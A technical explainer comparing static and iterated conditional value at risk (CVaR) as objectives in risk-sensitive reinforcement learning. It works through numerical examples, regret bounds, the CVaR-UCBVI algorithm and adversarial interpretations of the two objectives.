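# Iterated CVaR and static CVaR as objectives for risk-sensitive exploration

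## CVaR, repeated episodes and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most of its theory compares ways of acting by their average total reward. An average can hide rare disasters, because a robot that works slightly faster on most days but crashes one day in a thousand may still have the higher average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, often conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases, so at α = 0.05 it is the average over the worst 5%.

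In a task with many steps, a learner can apply CVaR once, to the total reward of the whole run (static CVaR), or at every step, to the value of the remaining steps (iterated CVaR). The two objectives can lead to different behaviour. They agree for a single random outcome, which is the easiest case to start with.

### CVaR of a single outcome

CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proposed it for choosing portfolios with a low risk of high losses. It is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and tail VaR. Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the worst share α of outcomes, while CVaR is the average over that whole share.

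*Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) illustrates the difference between VaR and CVaR with the uninsured owner of a $10,000 car. The owner has no accident with probability 92%, loses $2,500 with probability 7.5%, and loses the whole car with probability 0.5%. At α = 0.05, the VaR is −$2,500 and the CVaR is −$3,250. If the major accident instead cost $1 million, the CVaR would drop to −$102,250 while the VaR would stay at −$2,500.

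The choice of measure also changes what the owner should buy. Going uninsured costs $237.50 on average, high-deductible cover $272 and low-deductible cover $330, so a buyer who looks only at averages goes uninsured. At α = 0.05, high-deductible cover has a CVaR of −$2,112 and low-deductible cover has one of −$422 (own calculation from the same figures), and low-deductible cover ranks first despite its higher average cost.

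For a random return X, where higher is better, the formula is

CVaR_α(X) = sup over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α },

where (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of the threshold b, or zero if it does not fall short. Two papers that will matter throughout start from this formula: Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, who study the iterated objective, and Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, who study the static one and write τ for α.

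To see why maximising over b produces a tail average, suppose b increases slightly. The first term rises by the same amount, and the second term lowers the expression by that amount times the probability that X lies below b, divided by α. Raising b therefore increases the expression as long as that probability is less than α, and stops doing so at the VaR. There, the expression equals the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and letting α go to 0 gives the lowest possible outcome.

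Here is a small invented case, which comes from no paper. A gamble loses 1 with probability 0.1, loses 0.4 with probability 0.3, and loses nothing with probability 0.6. Take α = 0.2. The worst fifth of cases contains the whole 0.1 chance of losing 1, and it has room for another 0.1, which has to come out of the 0.3 chance of losing 0.4. The average loss over that fifth is

(0.1 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.7,

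against an overall average loss of 0.22. The formula agrees. Written as returns (1 minus the loss), the outcomes are 0, 0.6 and 1, the best threshold is b = 0.6, and the value there is 0.6 − (0.1 · 0.6)/0.2 = 0.3, which is 1 − 0.7.

The loss of 0.4 straddles the cut-off: a third of its probability belongs to the worst fifth and the rest does not. A tempting shortcut is to average over every outcome at least as bad as the cut-off. Here that would give 0.55, which is the average over the worst 40% of cases and so answers a different question. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, set out the exact rule. Outcomes strictly worse than the cut-off count in full, and the cut-off outcome counts only for as much probability as brings the total up to α. They also proved that this rule and the optimisation formula always give the same number. Sarykalin, Serraino and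 Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, describe the same operation as averaging a fractional number of scenarios. With six equally likely scenarios and a worst share of 5/12, CVaR takes the two worst scenarios whole and half of the third. (They label that case 7/12, because writers in finance often state the share they leave out. A "95% CVaR" there is α = 0.05 here.)

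The shortcut can also assign a combination of investments more risk than the sum of its parts, which is a worse defect than measuring the wrong quantity. Acerbi and Tasche's paper gives an example with two bonds that never default together. Suppose each has a 4% chance of losing 100 (the figures are added for illustration). At α = 0.05, the shortcut assigns a risk of 4 to each bond alone and 100 to the pair. CVaR assigns 80 to each and 100 to the pair, which is less than the sum. The problem doesn't arise when outcomes vary continuously. But in a model with finitely many states and fixed rewards, individual outcomes have positive probability, so the straddling case is the usual one in reinforcement learning.

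### Episodes, policies and the two objectives

The standard setting for the theory is a finite episodic Markov decision process with S states and A actions. Each episode starts from a fixed state and lasts H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The learner plays K episodes. It does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from the transitions it observes. The reward function is usually taken as known so that the analysis can focus on the harder problem of learning the transition probabilities.

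A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In Du and colleagues' work, the choice depends on the current state and the step number. Wang and colleagues also let it depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, because static CVaR requires tracking a budget. The return is the sum of rewards in one episode. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 minus the return.

In one line each, the objectives are:

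- Static CVaR: pick the policy whose return has the highest CVaR_α.
- Iterated CVaR: pick the policy with the highest value at the start, where a state's value is its immediate reward plus the CVaR_α of the next state's value, computed backward from the last step.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) interprets static CVaR as the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories, where a trajectory is one complete run through an episode. Iterated CVaR can't be interpreted this way in terms of complete runs, because it takes a worst fraction of a worst fraction, and so on through the episode. The two objectives can differ only when α is strictly between 0 and 1 and the episode contains at least two random events. With a single random event they are equal. At α = 1 both equal the average return, and as α approaches 0 both approach the worst return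 the policy can produce.

### Regret

A learner that starts out ignorant will play some poor policies. Regret adds up what they cost. If V* is the value of the best policy and V(π_k) is the value of the policy played in episode k, then

Regret(K) = Σ over k = 1, …, K of [ V* − V(π_k) ].

If the best policy has value 0.5 and a learner plays policies of value 0.3 for 100 episodes, its regret is 20. The regret of a learner that never improves grows in proportion to K. The usual target in this literature is regret that grows like √K, so that a hundred times as many episodes produce only ten times the regret and the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. Regret is calculated from the values of the policies rather than the rewards received, so a bad policy adds the same regret even when a lucky run earns a high reward.

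The objective determines what "value" means in the regret formula. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses the expected return. Wang and colleagues use the static CVaR of the return, and Du and colleagues use the iterated CVaR value at the starting state. The formula has the same form in all three papers, but the best policy, which serves as the benchmark, can differ. A static regret of 20 and an iterated regret of 20 therefore measure different quantities, and comparing them doesn't show which learner did better. Wang and colleagues list the iterated results among bounds that are "not directly comparable" with their own.

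*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) still uses the static definition, summing static-CVaR gaps over K episodes for a learner that sees possibly corrupted comparisons between trajectories. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar name for a different quantity, the CVaR of the regret itself.

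### Optimistic exploration

To keep regret low, a learner has to try unfamiliar actions, but no longer than necessary. Azar and colleagues explain why two simple approaches fail. A learner that plans with its current best estimates may settle too early on a mediocre policy and never collect the data that would correct it. Taking occasional random actions does provide data, but the exploration is undirected and learning may take exponentially long.

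Optimistic exploration gives every action the highest value consistent with the data. Before each episode, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), counts how often it has tried each action in each state and where that led, and uses the observed frequencies to estimate the transition probabilities. It then works backward from the last step, computing the value of each action under those estimates and adding a bonus. An action it has never tried in a given state gets the maximum possible value. In each state, it plays the action with the highest value. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the bonus is proportional to H/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state, so going from 25 tries to 100 halves the bonus. If the inflated value is accurate, the learner has found a good action. If it is too high, each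 further try shrinks the bonus and the action becomes less attractive.

Both CVaR papers keep this scheme but change the quantity being estimated and the bonus. Du and colleagues replace the average over next states with a CVaR and add a bonus of (H/α)·√(L/N), where L is a logarithmic factor. Wang and colleagues estimate the expected shortfall below a threshold, which is the term E[(b − X)⁺] in the formula. A smaller shortfall is better, so their optimistic estimate subtracts a bonus of √(L/N).

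The 1/α that seems to be missing from the second expression appears one line later, when the algorithm divides the shortfall by α to get a CVaR. This division also multiplies any error in the estimated shortfall by 1/α, which is a factor of 20 at α = 0.05 (own arithmetic). This amplification is the most basic reason why caution about the tail requires more data under either objective.

### Two scales for reward

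The other difference between those two bonuses is the factor H, which comes from how rewards are scaled. Du and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so a return can be as large as H, while Wang and colleagues scale the whole return to at most 1. Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the CVaR, and hence the regret, by the same constant, so a regret bound on the first scale will look about H times larger than the same result on the second.

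For example, in the risk-neutral case, the bound of Azar and colleagues is H·√(SAK) up to logarithmic factors, given enough episodes and rewards of up to 1 per step. Dividing by H converts this to √(SAK), the rate Wang and colleagues obtain on their own scale at α = 1. They also divide by H when comparing their static-CVaR bound with an earlier one by Bastani and colleagues.

Dividing by H is not always valid. In *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (a different Wang and Du) separate two assumptions that both keep the total reward at or below 1. The first limits the reward at each step to 1/H, and dividing by H is then correct. The second limits only the total, so a single step can have a reward of 1, and the older bound applies without the division. For the risk-neutral methods, this leaves a factor of H² in the number of episodes needed to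 find a near-optimal policy. Tasks in which one late event decides the whole return satisfy only the second assumption. For these tasks, dividing a bound from Du and colleagues' paper by H would give a smaller regret bound than the theorem guarantees.

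## The case for applying CVaR to the total return

Static CVaR is easy to explain without the formula because it is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. Anyone with a log of past returns can check it without a model of the environment, and its meaning does not depend on the length of the episode.

In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) argue that static CVaR measures the tail risk of the cumulative return directly, which is closer to how people understand risk in practice. They also cite earlier work for the claim that reapplying a risk measure at every step produces policies that are harder to interpret and often too cautious.

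Static CVaR is also applied to the total return, so it does not separately penalise a loss that is later recovered. A pension fund that falls in March and recovers by December has had an ordinary year, and a delivery robot that loses a minute at one crossing and makes it up at the next still arrives on time. If only the total matters to the people affected, an objective that penalises each dip separately misrepresents what they stand to lose.

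The difficulty is in the planning. When the total is what counts, the best action can depend on rewards the learner has already collected.

### How past rewards change the best action

Here is an invented case. The first reward of an episode is 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Either way, the learner arrives in the same state and chooses between a safe action, which pays 0.2, and a gamble, which pays 0.5 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.25 on average. At α = 0.2, the four possible plans have these values (own calculation):

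| Plan | Static CVaR |
|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0.45 |
| Always gamble | 0.375 |
| Safe after a bad start, gamble after a good one | 0.35 |
| Gamble after a bad start, safe after a good one | 0.475 |

The best plan takes different actions in the same state, depending on how the episode began. After a bad start, the return can't exceed 0.5, so the episode falls in the worst fifth whatever the learner does. CVaR averages the returns in that fifth, so the better action is the one with the higher average return. After a good start, the safe action is better because it guarantees a return of 0.7, while the gamble could lower the return to 0.5 and put the episode in the worst fifth.

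This looks a bit like a gambler chasing losses, and static CVaR does allow that. Anyone who accepts the objective also has to accept that the spread of outcomes stops affecting it once every possible outcome is below the cut-off.

### The remaining budget

A single number is enough to summarise the past, so the policy doesn't need to depend on the entire history. Computing a policy that did would be infeasible, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

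The formula for CVaR is a maximum over thresholds b, and the learner also maximises over policies. The order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so the learner can fix b first and then look for the policy with the smallest mean shortfall E[(b − X)⁺]. For a fixed b, this is an ordinary problem about averages with a single cost at the end of the episode. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, proved that the best policy for it needs only the current state and the remaining budget, which is b minus the rewards received so far. No policy that remembers more can do better. They call the extra number a "sufficient statistic" of the history. (Their paper minimises costs, with a risk level equal to 1 − α in the notation used here.)

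Let D_h(s, b) be the smallest achievable mean shortfall from state s at step h with remaining budget b. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the Bellman equations, which compute each step's values from those of the next, are

D_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺,

D_h(s, b) = min over a of E[ D_{h+1}(s′, b − r) ],

where r is the reward for action a and s′ is the next state. After the last step, any budget still left is the shortfall. Before that, the learner picks the action with the lowest average shortfall at the next step, after subtracting the reward from the budget. Once it has done this for all starting budgets, it solves the outer problem

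best CVaR_α = max over b in [0, 1] of { b − D_1(s_1, b)/α }.

In the invented case above, four starting budgets give the following results (own calculation):

| Starting budget b | After a bad start | After a good start | Mean shortfall | b − shortfall/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | safe | either | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | gamble | either | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | gamble | safe | 0.045 | 0.475 |
| 1 | gamble | gamble | 0.3 | −0.5 |

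The best budget is 0.7, and it recovers the best plan.

The outer search is hard because the best policy changes with b. For a single policy, the expression in braces is concave in b, so hill climbing would find the maximum. But the maximum of several concave curves need not be concave. In the example, the expression's slope increases from 0.5 to 0.75 at b = 0.4, where the best action after a bad start switches from safe to gamble. Bäuerle and Ott warn that computing the optimal policy is "quite hard" for this reason, and that evaluating a single starting budget requires solving an entire decision problem. However, the expression can't change arbitrarily fast with b, so a sufficiently fine grid of budgets will come close to the maximum.

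Bäuerle and Ott's own example is a gambler in a casino who starts with 5 units, plays five games with an 80% chance of winning each, and decides before every game how much to bet. They computed the best policy for twelve risk levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table below shows four of the policies, with the average final capital over the worst fraction α of simulated runs.

| Policy optimal for | α = 0.877 | α = 0.508 | α = 0.1855 | α = 0.025 |
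|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.877 | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.508 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.1855 | 8.47 | 8.09 | 6.50 | 0.08 |
| α = 0.025 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At α = 0.877, the gambler bets everything every time and ends with either 160 units or, with probability 67% (own calculation), nothing. At α = 0.025, the gambler never bets. Each policy has the best value in its own column, and each value is an average that the gambler could compute from a record of past evenings.

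One practical drawback is that the only cost arrives at the end of the episode, so a learning program gets little feedback before then. Muni and colleagues derive an equivalent Bellman operator that immediately credits each reward with the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. This operator converges to the right answer from any bounded starting guess.

### CVaR-UCBVI

So far the transition probabilities have been known. For a learner that has to discover them, Wang and colleagues combine the remaining budget with the optimistic exploration of UCBVI. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, repeats the following steps in every episode.

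1. Estimate the transition probabilities from past counts, as in UCBVI.
2. Set the shortfall after the last step to b⁺ for every state and budget.
3. Work backward from the last step. For each state, budget and action, average the next step's estimated shortfall under the estimated probabilities and subtract a bonus. Pick the action with the lowest result, and replace negative results by zero.
4. Choose the starting budget b that maximises b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α.
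5. Play the episode from that budget, subtracting each reward as it arrives and looking up the action for the current state and remaining budget.

Wang and colleagues call the estimates in step 3 pessimistic because, with high probability, they lie below the true optimal shortfall. The word is a little confusing, because a low estimate of the shortfall gives a high estimate of the CVaR, so the learner is still optimistic in the usual sense.

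The learner acts only in the original environment. It tracks the budget itself, and because it sees each reward, it always knows how the budget changes. A transition observed at one budget is just as informative about every other budget, so the simple bonus √(L/N) is the same for all of them. This avoids the large increase in exploration that adding a continuous variable to the state would normally require.

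It does require more computation. Steps 3 and 4 range over every budget between 0 and 1, which no computer can do exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore round every reward up to the next multiple of a small number η, which keeps the budgets on a finite grid. They take this idea from *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022). Rounding up keeps the learner optimistic, since the rounded task is at least as rewarding as the real one. A policy's real return is at most Hη below its rounded return.

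Wang and colleagues bound the extra regret from rounding by KHη/α and recommend η = 1/√K, for a total running time of order S²AHK². They describe the extra regret as lower-order at that setting, but substituting η = 1/√K gives H√K/α, which grows as fast in K as the main term (own calculation). The factor 1/α looks avoidable, because lowering every return by at most Hη lowers its CVaR by at most Hη, but the growth in K would remain. A finer grid with η = 1/K would remove that growth, but the running time would then grow like K³, so rounding makes the static objective need more computing time, though not more data.

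### What regret is unavoidable

The bounds below use the scale on which the whole return lies between 0 and 1, and they leave out constants and logarithms.

Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for static CVaR, √(S³AHK)/α. The introduction of their paper states a looser order than the theorem, with higher powers of H and A. Their algorithm builds optimism into its model of the environment instead of adding bonuses to the values. It moves a little probability from each estimated transition to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every remaining step, and it moves more for actions the learner has tried less. The theorem covers a family of objectives that weight the quantiles of the return. CVaR gives weight 1/α to the worst share α and none to the rest, so an error in the estimated distribution of returns can grow by a factor of at most 1/α in the objective.

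Wang and colleagues prove that for any α below 1/2 and any algorithm, there is a task on which the regret is at least of order √(SAK/α), given enough episodes.

The proof uses two slot machines that are hard to tell apart. The first pays 1 with probability 1 − α and otherwise nothing. Its failures make up exactly the worst share α of outcomes, so its CVaR is 0. The second pays 1 with probability 1 − α + ε and otherwise nothing. It fails with probability α − ε, so the worst share α also includes successes with probability ε, and its CVaR is ε/α. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the average payoffs are 0.95 and 0.96, while the CVaRs are 0 and 0.2 (own figures).

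To tell the machines apart, the learner needs a number of plays of order α/ε², or about 500 in this example. Wang and colleagues derive this from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one play provides for one distribution over the other, which here is at most 2ε²/α. With A machines and K plays, some machine gets only about K/A plays, so the learner can't reliably detect an ε below roughly √(αA/K). Suppose ε is of that size. Each play of the wrong machine costs ε/α, and over K plays this adds up to

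K · √(αA/K) / α = √(AK/α).

When failures are rare, a given difference in their probability is easier to detect, which helps by a factor of √α. But each mistake lowers CVaR by 1/α times as much as it lowers the average, so the combined effect is 1/√α. Being more cautious about the tail, which means choosing a smaller α, therefore requires more data under static CVaR with any algorithm.

Wang and colleagues use a tree to extend the argument from slot machines to tasks with many states. Each action leads to a different branch, and the only reward comes at a leaf, so each sequence of actions behaves like one slot machine. There are A^H sequences, which is about A·S because the tree's nodes are the states. This adds the factor S under the square root.

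### Closing the gap from above

CVaR-UCBVI with the simple bonus has regret of order √(SAHK)/α, which improves on the bound of Bastani and colleagues by a factor of S. A bonus based on a Bernstein inequality also removes the factor √H.

The refined bonus is proportional to the estimated spread of the next step's shortfall, so it is small where the outcome hardly varies. Each of the H steps in an episode contributes a variance, and by the law of total variance these sum to no more than the variance of the shortfall at the end of the episode. That shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1, however long the episode. The resulting bound is √(SAK)/α, which matches the lower bound in S, A and K for a fixed α. The remaining gap is a factor of √(1/α), or about 4.5 at α = 0.05 (own arithmetic).

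The gap comes from bounding the variance of the shortfall by 1, which is loose. If the chosen budget were exactly the VaR of the return, the return would fall short of it with probability at most α, so the variance of the shortfall would also be at most α. Replacing 1 by α inside the square root turns √(SAK)/α into √(SAK/α), which matches the lower bound. But the learner chooses its budget from estimates, and a budget that looks nearly optimal may still be far from the VaR.

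Wang and colleagues get around this by assuming that the return of every policy has a continuous distribution with a density of at least some p_min > 0. The outer objective then curves enough near its peak that a nearly optimal budget must be close to the VaR. Under this assumption, they obtain the sharper rate, and p_min affects only lower-order terms.

The assumption is strong. It rules out any model with finitely many states and fixed rewards, since such a model has only finitely many possible returns. It also rules out the slot machines used in the lower bound, whose returns are always 0 or 1. The matching upper and lower bounds therefore apply to different sets of problems, so calling the algorithm optimal on that basis is a bit generous. Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the assumption can be removed, but they show that it can't be as long as the proof has to locate the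 VaR. For example, after any number of flips of a fair coin, the sample median may be 0 or 1, and no estimator does reliably better.

### Removing the density assumption

Chen (2026), in the August preprint *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, obtains the sharper rate without the assumption or any change to the algorithm. The short proof bounds the mean shortfall at the chosen budget directly, so it doesn't depend on how close that budget is to the VaR.

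- Rewards are never negative, so a budget of 0 has no shortfall. The estimated objective at b = 0 is therefore 0.
- The learner picks the budget b that maximises the estimated objective, so the value there is at least 0. In other words, b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α is at least 0.
- It follows that the estimated shortfall is at most αb, and hence at most α.
- The true mean shortfall of the policy is the estimated one plus the estimation error, so it is at most α plus that error.
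- The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than itself, and its variance is at most its mean. The variance is therefore also at most α plus the estimation error.

The sum of the variances over K episodes is at most αK plus the total estimation error, which grows only as √K. Replacing the earlier proof's K with αK gives a leading term of √(SAK/α).

This argument works for the slot machine that pays 1 with probability 1 − α, where the older one fails. The CVaR objective for that machine equals 0 at every budget between 0 and 1, so there is no single best budget. Yet even at b = 1, the variance of the shortfall is α(1 − α), which is below α. Probability concentrated exactly at the threshold is not a problem either, because a return equal to the budget has no shortfall.

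The new step is easy to check by hand. The rest of Chen's proof takes its inequalities from the appendix of Wang and colleagues, so it depends on that appendix being correct. The result also holds for the rounded version of the algorithm, with the same extra KHη/α.

To get a feel for the sizes, take S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, α = 0.05 and a million episodes. No learner can have a regret above a million here. The leading terms, without constants and logarithms, come out as follows (own calculation):

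| Result | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/α | 4,000,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, simple bonus | √(SAHK)/α | 400,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, refined bonus | √(SAK)/α | 126,000 |
| Chen, refined bonus | √(SAK/α) | 28,000 |

The last two rows show only the leading terms of the bounds. Both theorems have further terms of order SAHK^{1/4}/α and S²AH/α, which Chen's argument does not reduce. In this example they come to about 253,000 and 80,000, far more than the improvement from 126,000 to 28,000. Chen gives the conditions under which the leading term dominates, and the stricter one in this case is K larger than S²A²H⁴/α², or 6.4 billion episodes (own calculation). If α shrinks as K grows, the extra terms may dominate however large K becomes. The preprint therefore settles how regret grows in the long run, but the theorem guarantees little for a learner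 with a realistic number of episodes. The actual regret may be much smaller than either bound.

Both CVaR-UCBVI theorems also assume that the learner knows the reward distribution for each state and action. This assumption is more restrictive than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where only the average reward matters, because planning over budgets requires the whole distribution. Bastani and colleagues estimate the rewards from data, and they attribute one of the extra √S factors in their bound to this estimation.

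### Why rare states do little damage

These bounds depend on the number of states but not on the minimum reach probability, which is the smallest positive chance that any policy has of reaching any state at any step. Bounds for iterated CVaR do contain a quantity of this kind.

The reason is that an error in some state counts in proportion to the true probability of visiting that state. This follows from a result by Wang and colleagues, who show that the gap between the current policy's true and estimated shortfall is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses (plus a smaller correction) along an episode, averaged over the episodes the policy actually generates. Dividing by α at the end can increase the error by at most a factor of 1/α.

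Suppose the policy reaches a state once in 10,000 episodes, and the learner's estimate of the shortfall from that state is off by 1, the largest possible error. At α = 0.05, the resulting error in the CVaR is at most 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002 (own calculation).

Rarely visited states contribute little to the total bonus, even though the learner has little data about them. If the policy visits a state with probability p, the learner has seen it about pk times after k episodes, and the bonus there is about 1/√(pk). But the bonus is weighted by p, so it contributes about √(p/k) per episode and 2√(pK) over K episodes, before the division by α (own calculation). This contribution shrinks with p because the weight falls faster than the bonus grows.

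*Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern in environments that may have an enormous number of states, where unknown features of dimension d determine the transition probabilities. With rewards of up to 1 per step, its algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best static CVaR after a number of episodes of order H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The exponents are large, but this bound also does not depend on a minimum reach probability.

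This is appropriate for someone who cares about the average over the worst share of episodes, because a state that almost never occurs can barely change that average. It also means that a learner can achieve low static regret even if it has learned almost nothing about how to act in rare states.

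## The case for applying CVaR at every step

Du and colleagues focus on tasks where ignorance about rare states can be fatal. Their example is an unmanned helicopter. At every moment of its flight, there is a small chance that a sensing or control failure will stop it from taking the planned action. The operator needs a policy that prevents a crash even if the failure happens. They consider static CVaR suitable for fields like finance, where a bad situation means a higher cost, and iterated CVaR suitable where it means fatal damage.

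The case for the iterated objective is strongest when an episode has already gone badly, because static CVaR can then stop rewarding caution, as in the earlier example of gambling after a bad start.

Here is an invented two-stage case at α = 0.2. The start leads with probability 0.1 to a danger state, and otherwise the episode ends without loss. In the danger state, the learner can accept a certain loss of 0.3 or take the gamble used earlier to explain CVaR, which loses 1 with probability 0.1, 0.4 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.6. The losses are as follows (own calculation):

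| Action in the danger state | Average loss there | CVaR of the loss there | Static CVaR from the start | Iterated CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Certain loss | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The gamble's static value is the average loss over the worst fifth of whole episodes. The learner loses 1 with probability 0.01 and 0.4 with probability 0.03, so this average is (0.01 · 1 + 0.03 · 0.4)/0.2 = 0.11. The iterated value instead uses the gamble's own CVaR of 0.7 as the loss in the danger state. At the start, the worst fifth consists of the 0.1 chance of reaching that state and another 0.1 chance of no loss, which gives (0.1 · 0.7)/0.2 = 0.35.

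Static CVaR ranks the gamble above the certain loss because the gamble's average loss is lower and the danger state falls entirely within the worst fifth of outcomes. Iterated CVaR reverses this ranking. Anyone who would choose the certain loss once in the danger state has a reason to prefer the iterated objective.

### Planning backward from the last step

The idea of applying CVaR at every step comes from insurance. In *The Iterated Cte*, Hardy and Wirch (2004) extended the conditional tail expectation (CTE), another name for CVaR, to many periods by applying it repeatedly, working backward from the end. They used the resulting measure on an insurance contract linked to share prices, with guaranteed payments at maturity or death. They also showed that the measure satisfies the consistency axiom from Riedel's *Dynamic coherent risk measures* (2004), which requires that judgements of risk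 made at different times do not contradict each other.

*Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (Ruszczyński, 2010) extends this kind of construction to problems where someone chooses actions. It derives backward equations for a general class of risk measures, both for a fixed number of steps and for an endless task with discounted costs. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives conditions under which backward planning finds the best policy and shows that iterated CVaR meets them. Du and colleagues take their equations from Chu and Zhang (2014), whom they also credit with showing that a single policy is best from every state and step.

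For rewards that depend only on the state and action, the Bellman equations are

V_{H+1}(s) = 0,

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR_α of V_{h+1}(s′), with s′ drawn from p(· | s, a),

V_h(s) = max over a of Q_h(s, a).

To evaluate a given policy instead of finding the best one, use the policy's own action in place of the maximum.

These equations contain no remaining budget because, by Osogami's argument, earlier rewards can't change which action is best. By the time the learner reaches a state, those rewards are a known constant. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the CVaR, so the value of every action shifts equally. This step fails for static CVaR, which is evaluated from the start of the episode, when those rewards are still random. The argument also requires monotonicity, meaning that a better value in a later state never makes an earlier state worse. The learner can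 then choose the best action in each state separately.

In the earlier example, the best plan under static CVaR was to gamble after a bad start and play safe after a good one. The iterated objective leads to the safe action in both cases, which lowers the static CVaR by 0.025 (own calculation).

Planning without a budget saves computing time. For each state, action and step, the learner sorts the possible next states by value and averages the worst share, which takes about S log S operations. Planning for K episodes therefore takes about S²AHK log S operations (own calculation), compared with S²AHK² for CVaR-UCBVI with its budget grid.

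Iterated CVaR captures losses that accumulate because its recursion carries the whole future total backward. It is easy to confuse with adding up a separate risk for each step's reward, which misses this accumulation. An example of Osogami's shows the difference. Someone can pay $1,000 today or accept, on each of 20 consecutive days, a 4.75% chance of having to pay $1,000. The second option costs $950 on average but could cost $20,000. Applying any utility function to each day's payment and adding up the results favors the second option. Iterated CVaR at α = 0.2 values that option at a cost of $4,750 without discounting (own calculation), so it favors the certain payment.

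Iterated CVaR takes later recoveries into account. A certain recovery fully cancels an earlier loss, and an uncertain one counts at its CVaR. The objection that iterated CVaR penalises every dip is therefore fair only when recovery is uncertain.

### Distorted transition probabilities

Taking a CVaR over next states is the same as taking an ordinary average with altered probabilities. Sort the next states from worst to best. Multiply the probability of each by 1/α, starting with the worst, until the new probabilities add up to 1. The state at the cut-off gets whatever is left, and every better state gets zero. If q denotes the new probabilities, then

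CVaR_α of V_{h+1}(s′) = Σ over s′ of q(s′) · V_{h+1}(s′).

In the two-stage case, iterated CVaR raises the chance of entering the danger state from 0.1 to 0.5. If the learner gambles there, the chance of losing 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of losing 0.4 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the chance of losing nothing drops to zero. The path to a loss of 1 has a true probability of 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 and a distorted probability of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. The iterated CVaR is the average loss under the distorted probabilities, 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.35.

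Iterated CVaR is therefore an ordinary average return in a harsher environment, where the transition probabilities are shifted toward the worst next states. These probabilities can change with the policy, because which next states are worst depends on what the policy does afterwards. A path that is rare in the real environment can be common in the harsher one, so rare states can matter much more for the regret of iterated CVaR than for that of static CVaR.

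### Two games against an adversary

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses an equivalent definition of CVaR that makes the two objectives easier to compare. For a single random loss, an adversary tries to make the average loss as large as possible by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may multiply each probability by any factor between 0 and 1/α, provided the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary does best by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes as far as the limit allows, and the resulting average is the CVaR.

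Under iterated CVaR, the adversary plays this game again at every transition, with a limit of 1/α each time. Chow and colleagues credit other work by Osogami with showing that optimizing an iterated risk measure is equivalent to planning for the worst model in a set, where the adversary changes the model at each state independently of its changes at other states.

Under static CVaR, the limit of 1/α applies to the whole trajectory. Chow and colleagues prove that static CVaR equals the worst average loss an adversary can cause by rescaling transition probabilities, when the factors along any trajectory multiply to at most 1/α. In their words, "the worst cannot happen at each time". At α = 0.2, the factors along each path can multiply to at most 5. The adversary can make the danger state five times as likely and leave the gamble alone, for an average loss of 0.5 · 0.22 = 0.11. Or it can make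 the danger state 2.5 times as likely and multiply the probabilities of the gamble's outcomes by up to 2, for an average loss of 0.25 · 0.44 = 0.11.

The two games give these probabilities when the learner gambles (own calculation):

| Loss over the episode | True probability | Iterated adversary | Static adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
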